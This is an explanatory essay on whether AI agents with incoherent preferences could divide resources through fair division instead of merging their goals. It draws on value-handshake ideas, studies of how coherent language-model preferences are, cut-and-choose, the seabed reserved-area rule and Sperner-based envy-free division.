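# Dividing resources instead of merging goals: fair division between AI agents with incoherent values

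## Merging goals, and dividing resources instead

Two AI agents with different goals may want the same resources, such as land, energy, computing power or, in the more speculative literature, galaxies. If each can damage the other, both would do better to settle than to fight. Writers discuss two kinds of settlement. The agents can divide the resources, so that each controls a *share* and uses it as it likes. Or they can *merge*, so that one new agent replaces them both and pursues an agreed mix of their goals. Merging could benefit the agents more, but the simplest method requires goals that fit on a numerical scale, which AI agents may not have. Division requires less of the agents, though how much less depends a good deal on what they are dividing and what they care about.

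The usual illustration comes from the blogger Scott Alexander. *Values handshakes*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, reproduces it. Humans have built an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, and aliens in the Andromeda galaxy have built one that wants thumbtacks. When the two meet, both have reasons to avoid war. Either might lose everything, and both would spend resources on weapons that could have gone into paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be left too weak to resist a third party, and nobody knows what a losing superintelligence might destroy before its defeat. Two superintelligences could also probably both predict who would win, which would leave little reason to fight.

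The two AIs could sign a treaty that gives each of them half the universe. Alexander thinks that agents who trust each other can do better. If both agree that the paperclip AI would have a 60% chance of winning a war, they could rewrite themselves as a single successor that wants paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60-40 mix. Alexander claims that this has further advantages over the treaty, for instance that the successor could put each resource to the use it suits best. People now call this arrangement a *value handshake*.

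The idea goes back to Wei Dai, a computer engineer who wrote to SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI, in the summer of 2008. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, started with two corporations that want to cooperate. If they trade, they must pay to bargain and enforce contracts, and they miss some deals because each lacks information the other has. Merging removes some of these problems but makes it harder to get people to work for the firm instead of themselves. Dai argued that AIs would avoid this last problem. Two AIs could build a third, check during construction that it will pursue the agreed goals, and then hand over everything they own. Dai thought this would be much easier than proving what code an existing rival is running. Minds that cannot merge physically but can modify themselves might each adopt the common goals instead, with a trusted third party checking that they did. Dai even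 suggested that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

### What goes into the sum

The third AI in Dai's proposal pursues a weighted average of two utility functions. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for better outcomes. If U₁ and U₂ are the functions of the two original agents, the successor's function is

U(x) = w · U₁(x) + (1 − w) · U₂(x)

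where x is an outcome and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the two agents have agreed on, 0.6 in Alexander's example. The successor then takes the course of action with the highest expected U. (Such a sum can end up handing everything to one side, so w = 0.6 is no promise of 60% of the universe.)

The formula requires a lot of each agent, starting with a utility function. Over a finite list of options, an agent has one only if its preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent prefers one or finds them equally good. They are transitive if an agent that prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. Such preferences rank the options, and it is always possible to assign numbers that match the ranking.

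A ranking still doesn't give enough information to compute the sum. Suppose agent 1 prefers A to B and B to C, with A worth 1 to it and C worth 0. Agent 2 has the opposite ranking, with C worth 1, B worth 0.5 and A worth 0. If B is worth 0.9 to agent 1 and agent 1's weight is w = 0.6, the sum is 0.60 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.40 for C, so the successor chooses B. If B is worth only 0.1 to agent 1, agent 1's ranking is the same, but the sum for B drops to 0.26 and the successor chooses A.

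So merging goals requires *cardinal utility*, a scale on which the size of a difference means something. *Ordinal judgments* are not enough, because they show only that one thing is better than another, not by how much. The standard way to get a cardinal scale is to look at an agent's choices between gambles, which must meet further conditions. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which tests language models against the theory, lists four conditions in all. They include completeness, transitivity and the requirement that, for any outcome ranked between a better and a worse one, some gamble between those two is equally good.

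The sum also requires a weight, w. Multiplying every number in U₂ by ten leaves agent 2's preferences unchanged but makes them count ten times as much in the sum. Choosing w therefore means deciding how much of one agent's good is worth a given amount of the other's. *Gains from trade*, a LessWrong post, recounts a project at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group in Oxford, that looked for a single right way to resolve negotiations or merge competing moral theories. Maximizing a weighted sum seemed evidently correct to the people involved, but every way of setting the weights had problems.

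The agents also have to merge their beliefs, and Dai noticed within two months that this can prevent the merger. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai has two AIs find a safe with a combination lock. Each AI values the contents at 3 units of utility. A try costs one dollar, which would buy 2 units elsewhere. Each AI is 90% sure that it knows the combination, but they disagree on what it is. On its own, each expects 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 units from a try, so it would try its combination. A successor that averages their beliefs gives each combination 45%, expects 0.45 × 3 = 1.35 units from a try, and tries neither. Both AIs can foresee this, so they would refuse to merge.

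### Gaps and cycles

In Dai's safe example both agents at least have utility functions. Preferences can fail to yield one in two ways.

*Incomplete preferences* have gaps, which are pairs of options where neither is better and the two are not equally good. For example, an agent might have no preference between a certain coral reef and a certain library, without finding them equally good. If the reef gained a few fish, the agent would prefer it to the original reef, but still not to the library. No assignment of numbers to the options can represent these preferences. If the reef and the library had different numbers, the agent would prefer the one with the higher number. If they had the same number, the richer reef would have a higher number than the library, and the agent would prefer it to the library.

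The other failure is a cycle. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found one in gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight language model. They gave it dilemmas in which a runaway car must hit one of two people. The model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No set of scores can reproduce these choices, because the athlete would have to score higher than the executive, the executive higher than the old woman, and the old woman higher than the athlete. Cycles also expose an agent to a "money pump". If the agent pays a little for every swap it likes, a trader can offer it a series of swaps that leaves it with what it started with and less money.

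The term *incoherent agent* covers both cases. Such an agent has nothing to put into the sum.

One can object to Dai, then, that if AIs turn out to have no explicit utility functions, the claim that they could merge is not much better than the claim that humans could. Dai has answered this in two ways. First, an AI that keeps improving itself will probably end up with a utility function or some other stable, explicit statement of its values, because that protects it against drift and manipulation and makes coordination easier. Second, AIs could merge without utility functions: they could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. Dai expects this to be much easier and cheaper for them than anything similar is for humans. (The nearest human equivalent Dai could think of was having children.)

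People disagree about whether self-improving agents would rewrite themselves to maximize one fixed function. *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, a 2023 LessWrong post, argues that the values of humans, animals and trained networks influence decisions in ways that depend on context, and that agents with such values would not rewrite themselves in this way. The author calls this low-confidence speculation. One commenter expects agents to resolve only the conflicts they care about, which would leave them well short of a single function for everything. Another points out that agents that don't rewrite themselves might still build maximizers, as humans may be doing now.

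Nothing rules out the negotiated successor, but it gives up the formula that determined how the successor would act where its parents disagree. The agents now have to bargain over that, and each must be able to judge whether a proposed successor is better than no deal. An agent can't make that judgment if gaps in its values leave the two options unranked.

### How coherent language models are

Language models are the closest thing to such agents that anyone can test. Several groups have tested them since 2025, and their results do not fully agree.

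The earliest evidence was the most favorable to merging. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question 20 times, swapping the order of the options in half the trials, then fitted a utility function to the answers and tested it on held-back pairs. For GPT-4o, the function predicted 92.0% of the choices, against 50.3% for a program that answers at random. Coherence also grew with scale. The quality of the fit correlated at 0.756 with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a preference cycle.

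Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models start on the tasks they chose, which may be better evidence of their preferences than having them only name a favourite. More capable models still had stronger preferences and fewer cycles.

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that fitting a function to a fixed set of answers proves much. They took outcomes from the *Utility Engineering* list and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so they had models compare all seven versions with the same alternative and counted how often a model's preference for the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. Across 16 model configurations, the average was 59.5%, with a range from 10.1% to 80.1%. The models ordered the versions correctly about 97% of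 the time when comparing two directly, so the low scores did not come from misjudging which version was better. Larger models did not consistently score higher. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.4-Mini scored 74.3% and the full GPT-5.4 only 58.6%. Reasoning mattered more than size, and the smallest model in that family beat the largest when only the smallest used reasoning. The test is strict, since one small dip fails the whole set of seven versions, so 59.5% does not mean that models contradict themselves in two choices out of five. Still, a coherent agent would score close to 100%.

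Part of the disagreement probably comes from averaging. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, in 60 sets of choices. A single ranking fitted 36 of the sets (60%). Only 8 sets (13%) met a stricter standard, which requires the model to follow the ranking with at least 90% probability for every pair. Listing the same pairs in reverse order changed the ranking, or how it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. When the researchers averaged each model's answers over all its sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, but it matched none of the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so their figures may hide some instability of this kind. However, Wasson and colleagues ran the models without reasoning, and the evidence from GPT-5.4 suggests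 that this makes models look less consistent than they can be.

Chawla and colleagues propose that the cycles come from a mixture of several consistent rankings within a model. In the seven models they tested, a single ranking with random noise could not explain the pattern of answers, and a mixture often predicted them better. A model would then be something like a committee, whose votes can form a cycle even if each member ranks the options consistently. The idea is attractive, but they found the same irregularities when they asked which of two cities has more people, and a conflict of values can't explain those.

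Merging goals requires knowing how strongly each agent prefers one option to another, as well as how it ranks them, and models are less consistent about strength than about rank. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had 12 models choose between investment portfolios. The rankings were transitive or very nearly so, but adding a plainly worse third portfolio could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, what a described customer would pay for various flights, apartments and hotel rooms. Separately, they asked what change in price would make the customer indifferent between two offers. No single set of dollar values reproduced both kinds of answer. The best-fitting values missed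 by 1.6–6.1% of the price for flights and apartments and by 18.9–44.9% for hotels. The models were judging for a customer, so these results are only indirect evidence about values of their own.

It is also unclear whether the measured preferences are goals that a model would bargain for. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports utility functions for seven models that predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, as good a fit as any reported. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Blind judges preferred the work written for a highly ranked outcome over the work written for a low-ranked one 51.2% of the time, which is about chance. Simply urging the models to do well raised the figure to 76.8%.

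Current models seem to rank options tolerably well but to measure the strength of their preferences badly. Newer models have already overtaken the ones in these studies, and they may be more coherent if the trend that Mazeika, Wang and their colleagues found continues. But it would be rash to design a peace settlement that works only if both sides have a cardinal utility function.

### Dividing instead

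The proposal is that the agents agree on who controls what, and each then does as it likes with its own share. The agent that could not weigh reefs against libraries never has to. It can build some of each, or put off the decision for a thousand years, without making its rival wait. No one has to work out how many paperclips a reef is worth, because the agents' values are never added together. Each agent only has to rank the possible shares. Gaps and cycles in its preferences can still make that difficult, but only if they fall between shares that are on offer.

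Mathematicians and economists have studied such problems since the middle of the twentieth century under the name of fair division, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. A division is *envy-free* if each agent finds its own share at least as good as any other. If one agent prefers the north of an island and the other the south, and each gets the part it prefers, neither envies the other. Agents with gaps in their preferences may only be able to achieve a weak form, in which no agent finds another share better than its own. If the owner of the library cannot compare it with the reef, it does not envy the reef's owner in this weak sense, even though it would not call the library "at least as good".

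A division among n agents is *proportional* if each gets at least 1/n of the total value by its own measure. With three agents, each must think that it holds at least a third of the value. Proportionality therefore requires numerical values that can be added up, whereas envy-freeness requires only comparisons. This difference is large for incoherent agents, which may not have such values. If the agents do have them and divide everything, every envy-free division is proportional. A proportional division is also envy-free when there are two agents, but not always when there are three, because an agent may hold exactly a third by its own measure and think that one of the others has the remaining two thirds.

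A division can pass both tests and still be wasteful. If two agents each get half the iron and half the copper, neither has reason to envy the other. But if one can use only iron and the other only copper, swapping the metal they can't use leaves both better off. A *mutual gain* is a change that makes at least one agent better off and none worse off, by their own judgments. An outcome is *efficient* if it allows no further mutual gain.

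All of this assumes that an agent can judge a share. It can if it has *separable values*, meaning it can rank its own possible shares without knowing what others do with theirs. An agent that cares only about the paperclips it makes itself prefers a large iron mine to a small one, whatever its neighbours do. But an agent that wants nobody anywhere to suffer may care more about events in a neighbour's share than about anything in its own. Economists use the word *externality* for a benefit or harm to one agent from what another agent receives or does with its share. The textbook example is smoke that drifts over a border.

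Some goods are also *indivisible*, meaning they lose their value or function when split. Half a bridge is no use to either of two claimants, so they have to give one of them the whole bridge or run it together.

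## Two agents: one cuts, the other chooses

Two agents can divide resources by having one cut them into two parts and the other choose a part. The cutter keeps the remaining part. Children share cake this way, and researchers use the word "cake" for whatever the agents are dividing, such as land, energy or machine time. The method requires very little of either agent, so it is a good first test of the idea that incoherent agents should divide resources instead of merging their goals.

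### What each side has to judge

Endriss (2010), in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division*, separates the rules from the advice to the players. The rules require only that one player cuts and the other picks. The advice is for the cutter to make two parts it values equally and for the chooser to take the part it prefers. Nobody has to check whether the players follow this advice, because a player that ignores it risks only its own share.

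An agent that follows the advice has few judgments to make. The cutter considers possible cuts one at a time, comparing only the two parts of each, until it finds a cut where it would accept either part equally. The chooser makes one comparison, between the cutter's two parts. *Guarantees in Fair Division* (Bogomolnaia and Moulin, 2020) points out that neither agent has to rank all the possible shares, and neither reveals much about itself. If the agents are dividing debts or chores along with the good things, they don't even have to say which items they mind.

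A cutter that wants an island can always divide it into two parts it considers equally good. Suppose it slides a line across the island from west to east. At the start, the western part is nothing and the eastern part is the whole island, and at the end it is the other way round. The cutter's preference must therefore switch from the eastern part to the western part somewhere along the way, and at the switch the two parts are equally good to it.

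This argument rests on two assumptions. First, a small change in a share must change its value only slightly, which fails if the line has to pass something indivisible, such as a bridge. Second, the cutter must be able to compare the two shares wherever the line is drawn. Bogomolnaia and Moulin satisfy both by giving each agent a continuous utility function.

### The least that each agent can get

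An agent that knows nothing about its rival can still work out the worst that can happen to it. Bogomolnaia and Moulin call this its guarantee. The cutter can assume that it will always end up with the part it likes less, and pick the cut where that part is as good as possible. So the cutter gets at least the worse share of its best cut:

Maxmin(u) = the maximum, over all cuts {S, T}, of min(u(S), u(T))

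where S and T are the two parts and u is the agent's utility function. The chooser always gets the part it likes more, but has no control over the cut. It gets at least the better share of its worst cut:

minMax(u) = the minimum, over all cuts {S, T}, of max(u(S), u(T))

For any one agent, the cutter's guarantee (Maxmin) is at least as high as the chooser's (minMax). If a cut produces two parts that the agent values equally, their common value is at least minMax, the lowest value the better part can have across all cuts, and at most Maxmin, the highest value the worse part can have. If values are additive, meaning that a share is worth the sum of its pieces, both guarantees are exactly half the value of the whole.

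When values are not additive, the two guarantees can differ greatly. Bogomolnaia and Moulin give the example of Ann and Bob, who must divide all 10 units of something, such as hours spent on an activity, between them. Ann prefers a moderate amount and values x units at x(12 − x). Bob prefers either a lot or nothing to a little, and values x units at x(x − 6).

| Units | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
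|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to Ann | 0 | 11 | 20 | 27 | 32 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 32 | 27 | 20 |
| Value to Bob | 0 | −5 | −8 | −9 | −8 | −5 | 0 | 7 | 16 | 27 | 40 |

If Ann cuts, her safest cut is 5 and 5, which gives her 35 whatever Bob does. (If she cut 4 and 6, she might get the 4, worth 32 to her.) Bob then has to take 5 units, which are worth −5 to him. If Bob cuts, an even cut would also give him −5. He does better by cutting 0 and 10, because the worse part is then worth 0 to him. Ann prefers 10 units to none, so she takes them and gets 20.

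So Ann's guarantee is 35 as the cutter and 20 as the chooser, and Bob's is 0 as the cutter and −5 as the chooser. No division gives both of them their guarantees as cutter. To get at least 0, Bob would need either nothing or at least 6 units. That would leave Ann with all 10 units or at most 4, and neither is worth more than 32 to her.

The outcome when Bob cuts is also wasteful. If Ann handed 7 of her 10 units to Bob, her value would rise from 20 to 27 and his from 0 to 7. Bob can't achieve this by cutting 3 and 7, because Ann always prefers the larger part and would take the 7. Endriss gives another case where both agents could do better. If one agent mainly wants the middle of a cake and the other wants both ends, an efficient division needs two cuts, but the cutter makes only one.

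Bob also envies Ann, since he has nothing and she has 10 units that he would value at 40. He could have avoided envy by cutting evenly, but his share would then have been worth −5 to him. This conflict between playing safe and avoiding envy can't arise if both agents always value more at least as much as less. In that case, the best of the equal cuts is also the safest cut.

These choices depend only on how Ann and Bob rank the amounts, not on the sizes of the values in the table. If we cube every value, Ann's 35 becomes 42,875 and Bob's −5 becomes −125, but their rankings stay the same. Ann still cuts 5 and 5. Bob still cuts 0 and 10, and Ann still takes the 10. We can also state the guarantees without assigning numbers to value. Ann is sure of a share she likes as much as 5 units when she cuts, and a share she likes as much as 10 units when she chooses.

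A merged agent could not ignore the numbers, because its choice depends on how strongly each side prefers one option to another.

### How far ordinal judgments go

Some fair division needs more than ordinal judgments. Endriss notes that researchers in the field, unlike those who study voting, usually assume cardinal utility, partly because of the standards of fairness they use.

Envy-freeness and efficiency pass the test, because both depend only on which of two things an agent prefers.

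Proportionality, as researchers usually define it, depends on more than how an agent ranks the possible shares. Suppose one of two agents values the whole at 1 and its share at 0.6, which is more than the half that proportionality requires. Squaring all of that agent's values leaves its ranking unchanged, but the share is now worth 0.36, which is less than half. "Half the value" has meaning only once we choose a scale, and researchers usually choose an additive one.

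Endriss warns that proportionality can be too easy to satisfy, or impossible, when the value of a bundle isn't the sum of the values of its items. Two copies of the same map may be worth hardly more than one, so if two agents get one copy each, both have nearly the full value. A left glove and a right glove are worth little apart, so if each agent gets one, both have less than half the value of the pair.

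Two agents with additive values can avoid this problem by comparing parts instead of measuring them. When the whole is divided in two, a part is worth at least half exactly when it is at least as good as the other part, so an agent can make sure of half by comparing the two. This works only because the values are additive, since a ranking alone doesn't establish that the preferred part is worth half.

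Without additivity, an agent can still use standards that depend only on its ranking. Equal split requires that an agent like its share at least as much as an equal portion of every good. This makes sense for fuel or processor time, where one unit is like another, but not for an island where every hectare is different. The chooser's guarantee, minMax, also depends only on the ranking and applies much more widely, but it can be worth nothing.

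In an example from Bogomolnaia and Moulin, the agent that chooses can end up with nothing of value. There is one unit each of two goods, say two metals. One agent makes an alloy from equal amounts of both, so it values a share at the smaller of the two amounts. The other agent can use only one metal at a time, so it values a share at the larger amount. If the alloy-maker cuts, it puts half of each metal in each part, and both agents get a value of ½. If the other agent cuts, it puts all of one metal in one part and all of the other metal in the other. It is then sure of getting 1, as much as it would get from owning everything. Both parts are useless to the alloy-maker, so it gets 0 whichever it chooses. This division is still envy-free, because the alloy-maker also values the other agent's part at 0.

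So the claim is right about the procedure and about envy-freeness. But an agent relying on envy-freeness should know that its own share can be worthless even if it doesn't prefer the other agent's.

### Agents with gaps in their preferences

The agents so far could rank any two shares. Now suppose the cutter is the agent that cannot compare a coral reef with a library. The reef is at the northern end of an island and the library is at the southern end, with 100 hectares of open ground between them. The agent also wants ground. It prefers the library's part if the reef's part includes less than 10 hectares, and prefers the reef's part if that part includes more than 90. From 10 to 90 hectares, it cannot rank the two.

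As the line moves south, this agent goes from preferring one part to preferring the other without finding them equally good at any position. In between, it has no preference, and adding a hectare to one side, like adding a few fish to the reef, doesn't give it one. If the parts were equally good, the agent would prefer the side with the extra hectare. The proof that equal halves exist fails here because it needs the cutter to be able to compare the two parts at every position of the line.

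The cutter can still make a cut by placing the line anywhere in the range where it cannot rank the two parts. Whichever part the chooser leaves, the cutter will not prefer the other. This is the weak form of envy-freeness, and in one respect it is easier to achieve than the ordinary form, because the cutter has an 80-hectare range of acceptable positions for the line, while a coherent agent might have only one.

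This guarantees little. Suppose the cutter puts 15 hectares with the reef, and the chooser takes the library with the other 85. The cutter doesn't envy the chooser in the weak sense, but it would certainly have preferred the reef with 50 hectares, and a cut at 50 would also have been weakly envy-free. Weak envy-freeness compares an agent's share only with the other share in the same division, not with what the agent could have had under a different one. The cutter can't use its Maxmin guarantee to pick a better cut either, because neither part is the worse one, and moving the line improves one part at the expense of the other.

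The guarantee also weakens as an agent becomes able to compare fewer shares. If it cannot compare any two separate shares, every division is weakly envy-free for it, even one that gives it a pebble and its rival the rest of the island. An agent that wants more protection has to add a demand in terms it can judge. For example, the agent on the island knows that more ground is better than less, so it could insist on half the ground, whichever building or reef comes with it.

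The cutter avoids this problem when the resources are uniform. If it is dividing only fuel, metal and processor time, it can split each one evenly between the two parts. Even an agent that can't say how fuel compares with metal should find two identical parts equally good. The cutter may miss some mutual gains this way, but it is sure of half of everything. It faces comparisons it can't make only when it has to divide things that have no duplicate, like the reef and the library.

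A chooser with gaps has a different problem, because it must take one of the parts even when it can't rank them. It will get stuck unless it is willing to pick arbitrarily. Whichever part it then picks, the outcome is weakly envy-free from its side. But if it always takes the reef when it has no preference, and the cutter knows this, the cutter can put only 10 hectares with the reef and keep the library and 90 hectares for itself. Tossing a coin would be safer, since the cutter would then risk being left with the reef and 10 hectares.

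Cycles are less of a problem than gaps, at least with two agents. A cycle needs three or more options, and the chooser sees only two. The cutter also compares one pair at a time. It needs an opinion about each pair to find two equal parts, but these opinions don't have to form a ranking unless it wants the best of several equal cuts. A more practical worry is that, in tests by Ajayi and colleagues, a language model's preference for an outcome often dipped at some point as the outcome got better. A cutter like that might switch which part it prefers several times as the dividing line moves, and stop where the parts only briefly seemed equal.

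### When the cutter knows what the chooser wants

If values are additive and neither agent knows the other's tastes, choosing is usually better than cutting. Endriss points out that a cutter who plays safe gets exactly half by its own measure, while the chooser usually gets more than half by its own, because the two rarely agree on what an equal split is.

This reverses when the cutter knows the chooser's values. Suppose a territory consists of coast and forest. The cutter values the whole coast and the whole forest at 0.5 each, while the chooser values them at 0.8 and 0.2. If the cutter makes the safe cut, with the coast as one piece and the forest as the other, the chooser takes the coast and gets 0.8, and the cutter gets 0.5.

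A cutter that knows these figures can do better by offering a little over five eighths of the coast as one part and the forest with the rest of the coast as the other. Five eighths of the coast is worth 0.5 to the chooser, so the chooser barely prefers the first part and takes it. The cutter keeps the other part, which it values at almost 0.69. The division is still envy-free and proportional, but nearly all of the benefit from their different tastes has moved from the chooser to the cutter.

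This cut is a gamble, though. If the cutter has misjudged the chooser, it may end up with the strip of coast, which is worth only about 0.31 to it, and it will envy the chooser. With these numbers, the cut is worth trying if the cutter is more than 50% sure that the chooser will take the strip. An agent needs cardinal utilities to calculate whether a risky cut is worth it, but it can make the safe cut with only a ranking.

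Two AIs that can predict each other well would therefore care a lot about who cuts. Bogomolnaia and Moulin note that the procedure does not treat the agents alike. Tossing a coin for the roles gives both agents an equal chance at each role, and a chooser can also protect itself by keeping its tastes private until the cutter has cut.

### Dividing the deep seabed

Governments have used a version of this procedure to share out mining sites on the ocean floor. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction is the common heritage of humankind, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica regulates mining there. The drafters had to deal with the fact that only a few rich countries had the ships and money to survey the seabed.

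Their solution is in Annex III, Article 8 of the Convention, which ISA (2025) reprints with the changes governments agreed in 1994. An applicant must propose an area large and valuable enough for two mining operations, divide it into "two parts of equal estimated commercial value", and hand over all its data on both parts. The Authority then has 45 days to designate one part as reserved, or up to 90 if it asks an expert to check that the data are complete. It keeps the reserved part for developing countries or for its own future mining company, the Enterprise. The applicant gets the other part.

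The applicant is the cutter and the Authority is the chooser, but the drafters didn't rely on self-interest alone. They made equal division a legal duty, whereas in the ordinary procedure it is only good advice. The parts are compared by commercial value, which both sides can estimate in money, rather than by each side's own preferences. The applicant must also share its data, because it has surveyed the site and the Authority has not. Without the data, an applicant could offer a rich part and a poor part that looked the same from the surface, and have an even chance of keeping the rich one.

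According to ISA's *Current Status of the Reserved Areas with the International Seabed Authority* (2024), an independent commission of experts checks that the two parts are equal in estimated value and recommends which one to reserve. Under the rule, applicants had contributed about 1.39 million square kilometres of seabed rich in polymetallic nodules, which are lumps of metal ore. Seven contractors sponsored by developing countries had taken up 502,411 square kilometres of this. Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), for example, got four blocks in 2011 from areas that German, Russian and eastern European applicants had given up. One Chinese organisation contributed a reserved area, and another Chinese company, China Minmetals, later got its own site from the reserved areas.

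Applicants seeking two other kinds of ore, metal sulphides and cobalt-rich crusts, struggled to collect enough survey data to identify two sites of equal value. This left them in much the same position as the cutter on the island, though their problem was missing information rather than a gap in their preferences. The Authority's Council let them offer a future stake in a joint venture with the Enterprise instead of a reserved area. Every sulphide applicant and three of the four crust contractors chose to share ownership in this way instead of dividing.

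Even for nodules, "equal" is a rough estimate. Surveyors took samples 10 to 15 kilometres apart in some reserved areas and up to 100 kilometres apart in others, with different methods. The Authority itself judges that the data are not good enough to classify the deposits by mining industry standards.

The chooser has not been able to make much use of its part either. The Enterprise was still in development in August 2026, according to RIFS's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026). Under the 1994 changes, the applicant that gave up an area has first refusal on any joint venture with the Enterprise there. The Enterprise has 15 years to apply to work the area, counted from the date of the reservation or from its own start as an independent body, whichever is later. If it does not, the original applicant may apply, provided it offers the Enterprise a partnership in good faith. A cutter may therefore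 eventually be allowed to mine both parts.

Nobody has yet mined either half commercially. The Authority has issued exploration contracts but has authorised no mining, and RIFS reports that talks on the mining rules will continue into 2027. In April 2025 the US government ordered its agencies to help companies mine the international seabed under American law rather than through the Authority. The Metals Company, the parent of NORI and of a similar company that Tonga sponsors, then announced that it would pursue mining through its US subsidiary, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (2026) recounts.

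The Authority's Council asked for an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations, and the two companies took the Authority to an international tribunal. The tribunal issued interim orders on 18 July 2026 without deciding the main dispute. Two days later the Council extended NORI's exploration contract by five years, as PINA's *Naoero backs fair seabed governance as ISA extends NORI exploration contract* (2026) reports. The Metals Company is also still seeking a US exploration licence and mining permit, and said in November that it expected a decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

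## Three or more agents: asking each which piece it prefers

Cutting and choosing doesn't reliably prevent envy among three agents. If one agent cuts an island into three pieces it likes equally, the other two may both want the same piece, and the one that doesn't get it will envy the other. In a different method, a mediator proposes ways to cut the island, and the agents only say which piece they would take.

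Forest Simmons worked this out around 1980 as a graduate student. He presented it to maths clubs and schools but never submitted it for publication. Su wrote it up in *Rental Harmony* (1999) and extended it to housemates sharing rent.

### Each cut is a point in a triangle

Suppose agents A, B and C are dividing a strip of land that runs 30 km from west to east. Two boundary lines make three pieces, numbered 1, 2 and 3 from the west. Call each placement of the lines a cut. The lengths of the three pieces determine the cut and add up to 30 km, so each possible cut is a point in a triangle. At each corner, one piece is the whole strip and the other two are empty. Along each side, one piece is empty. Nearby points are nearly identical cuts.

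The mediator covers the triangle with a grid of small triangles. It assigns every grid point an owner so that each small triangle has one corner owned by A, one by B and one by C. Then it asks each point's owner which piece they would choose if the land were cut the way that point represents. The answer, 1, 2 or 3, becomes the point's label.

The mediator is looking for a small triangle with all three labels, which I'll call full.

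The triangle's corners belong to three different agents, each of whom chose a different piece at nearly the same cut. On a fine enough grid, the differences between the three cuts are too small to matter.

### A grid worked by hand

Suppose the best soil is in the westernmost 10 km of the strip and all the ore is in the easternmost 10 km. A wants soil and B wants ore, and each would choose the 10 km it likes over the other 20. C just wants as much land as possible. A grid with points every 10 km has ten points and nine small triangles. A owns the corners and the centre, and B and C alternate around the sides.

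| Lengths of pieces 1, 2 and 3 (km) | Owner | Piece chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 30, 0, 0 | A | 1 |
| 0, 30, 0 | A | 2 |
| 0, 0, 30 | A | 3 |
| 20, 10, 0 | B | 2 |
| 10, 20, 0 | C | 2 |
| 0, 20, 10 | B | 3 |
| 0, 10, 20 | C | 3 |
| 10, 0, 20 | B | 3 |
| 20, 0, 10 | C | 1 |
| 10, 10, 10 | A | 1 |

Exactly one small triangle is full. At its corners, A chooses piece 1 from the cut (10, 10, 10), C chooses piece 2 from (10, 20, 0), and B chooses piece 3 from (0, 20, 10). The average of these three cuts is (6⅔, 16⅔, 6⅔). With this average cut, A gets two thirds of the good soil, B gets two thirds of the ore, and C gets more than half the land.

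We can check this division for envy using numbers the mediator never needed. Suppose A values the western 10 km at 8 and each of the other two stretches at 1. Then A values its own piece at about 5.3 and C's piece at 4. B's position is the mirror image of A's, and C has the longest piece, so nobody is envious.

### Why there is always a full triangle

The guarantee comes from a lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. Suppose the three corners of the big triangle have different labels, and every point along a side has the label of one of that side's two corners. Then the number of full triangles is odd, so there is at least one.

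The agents' answers meet these conditions if no agent ever chooses an empty piece. At a corner, only one piece contains any land, so the corner's owner must choose it. On the side where piece 3 is empty, the owners choose piece 1 or 2.

Su proves the lemma by treating each small triangle as a room and each edge with a 1 at one end and a 2 at the other as a door. Only one outer side of the large triangle can have doors, because one of the other two sides has no 1s and the other has no 2s. Along that side, the labels start at 1 and finish at 2, so they must switch an odd number of times. Each switch is a door, so the number of outer doors is odd.

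A room has at most two doors, and it has exactly one only if it is full. A walk starts by entering through an outer door and leaves each room by its other door, if there is one. The walk can't enter a room twice, so it has to end, either in a full room or back outside through another outer door. Walks that end outside use the outer doors in pairs. Since the number of outer doors is odd, at least one walk must end in a full room.

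In the worked grid, the only outer door is between (30, 0, 0) and (20, 10, 0). The walk passes through three rooms and stops in the fourth, which is the full triangle. This walk uses the answers at only six of the ten points, so a mediator that follows the doors can skip the other four.

The same argument works for more agents. With four, the triangle becomes a tetrahedron and the doors become triangles labelled 1, 2 and 3.

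### From three similar cuts to one

In a full triangle, each agent still chooses at a slightly different cut. To show that a single cut can satisfy all three, Su repeats the search on finer and finer grids. The full triangles shrink, and some sequence of them converges to a single point. There are only six ways to match three agents with three pieces, so at least one matching must occur infinitely often along the sequence. If that matching gives piece 1 to A, then A chooses piece 1 at cuts as close as we like to the limiting cut. The limiting cut is envy-free if each agent also prefers its matched piece there.

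The whole proof needs two assumptions about the agents:

- They are "hungry": they prefer any piece with something in it to an empty piece.
- Their preferences are "closed": an agent that prefers a certain piece at every cut in a converging sequence also prefers it at the limit.

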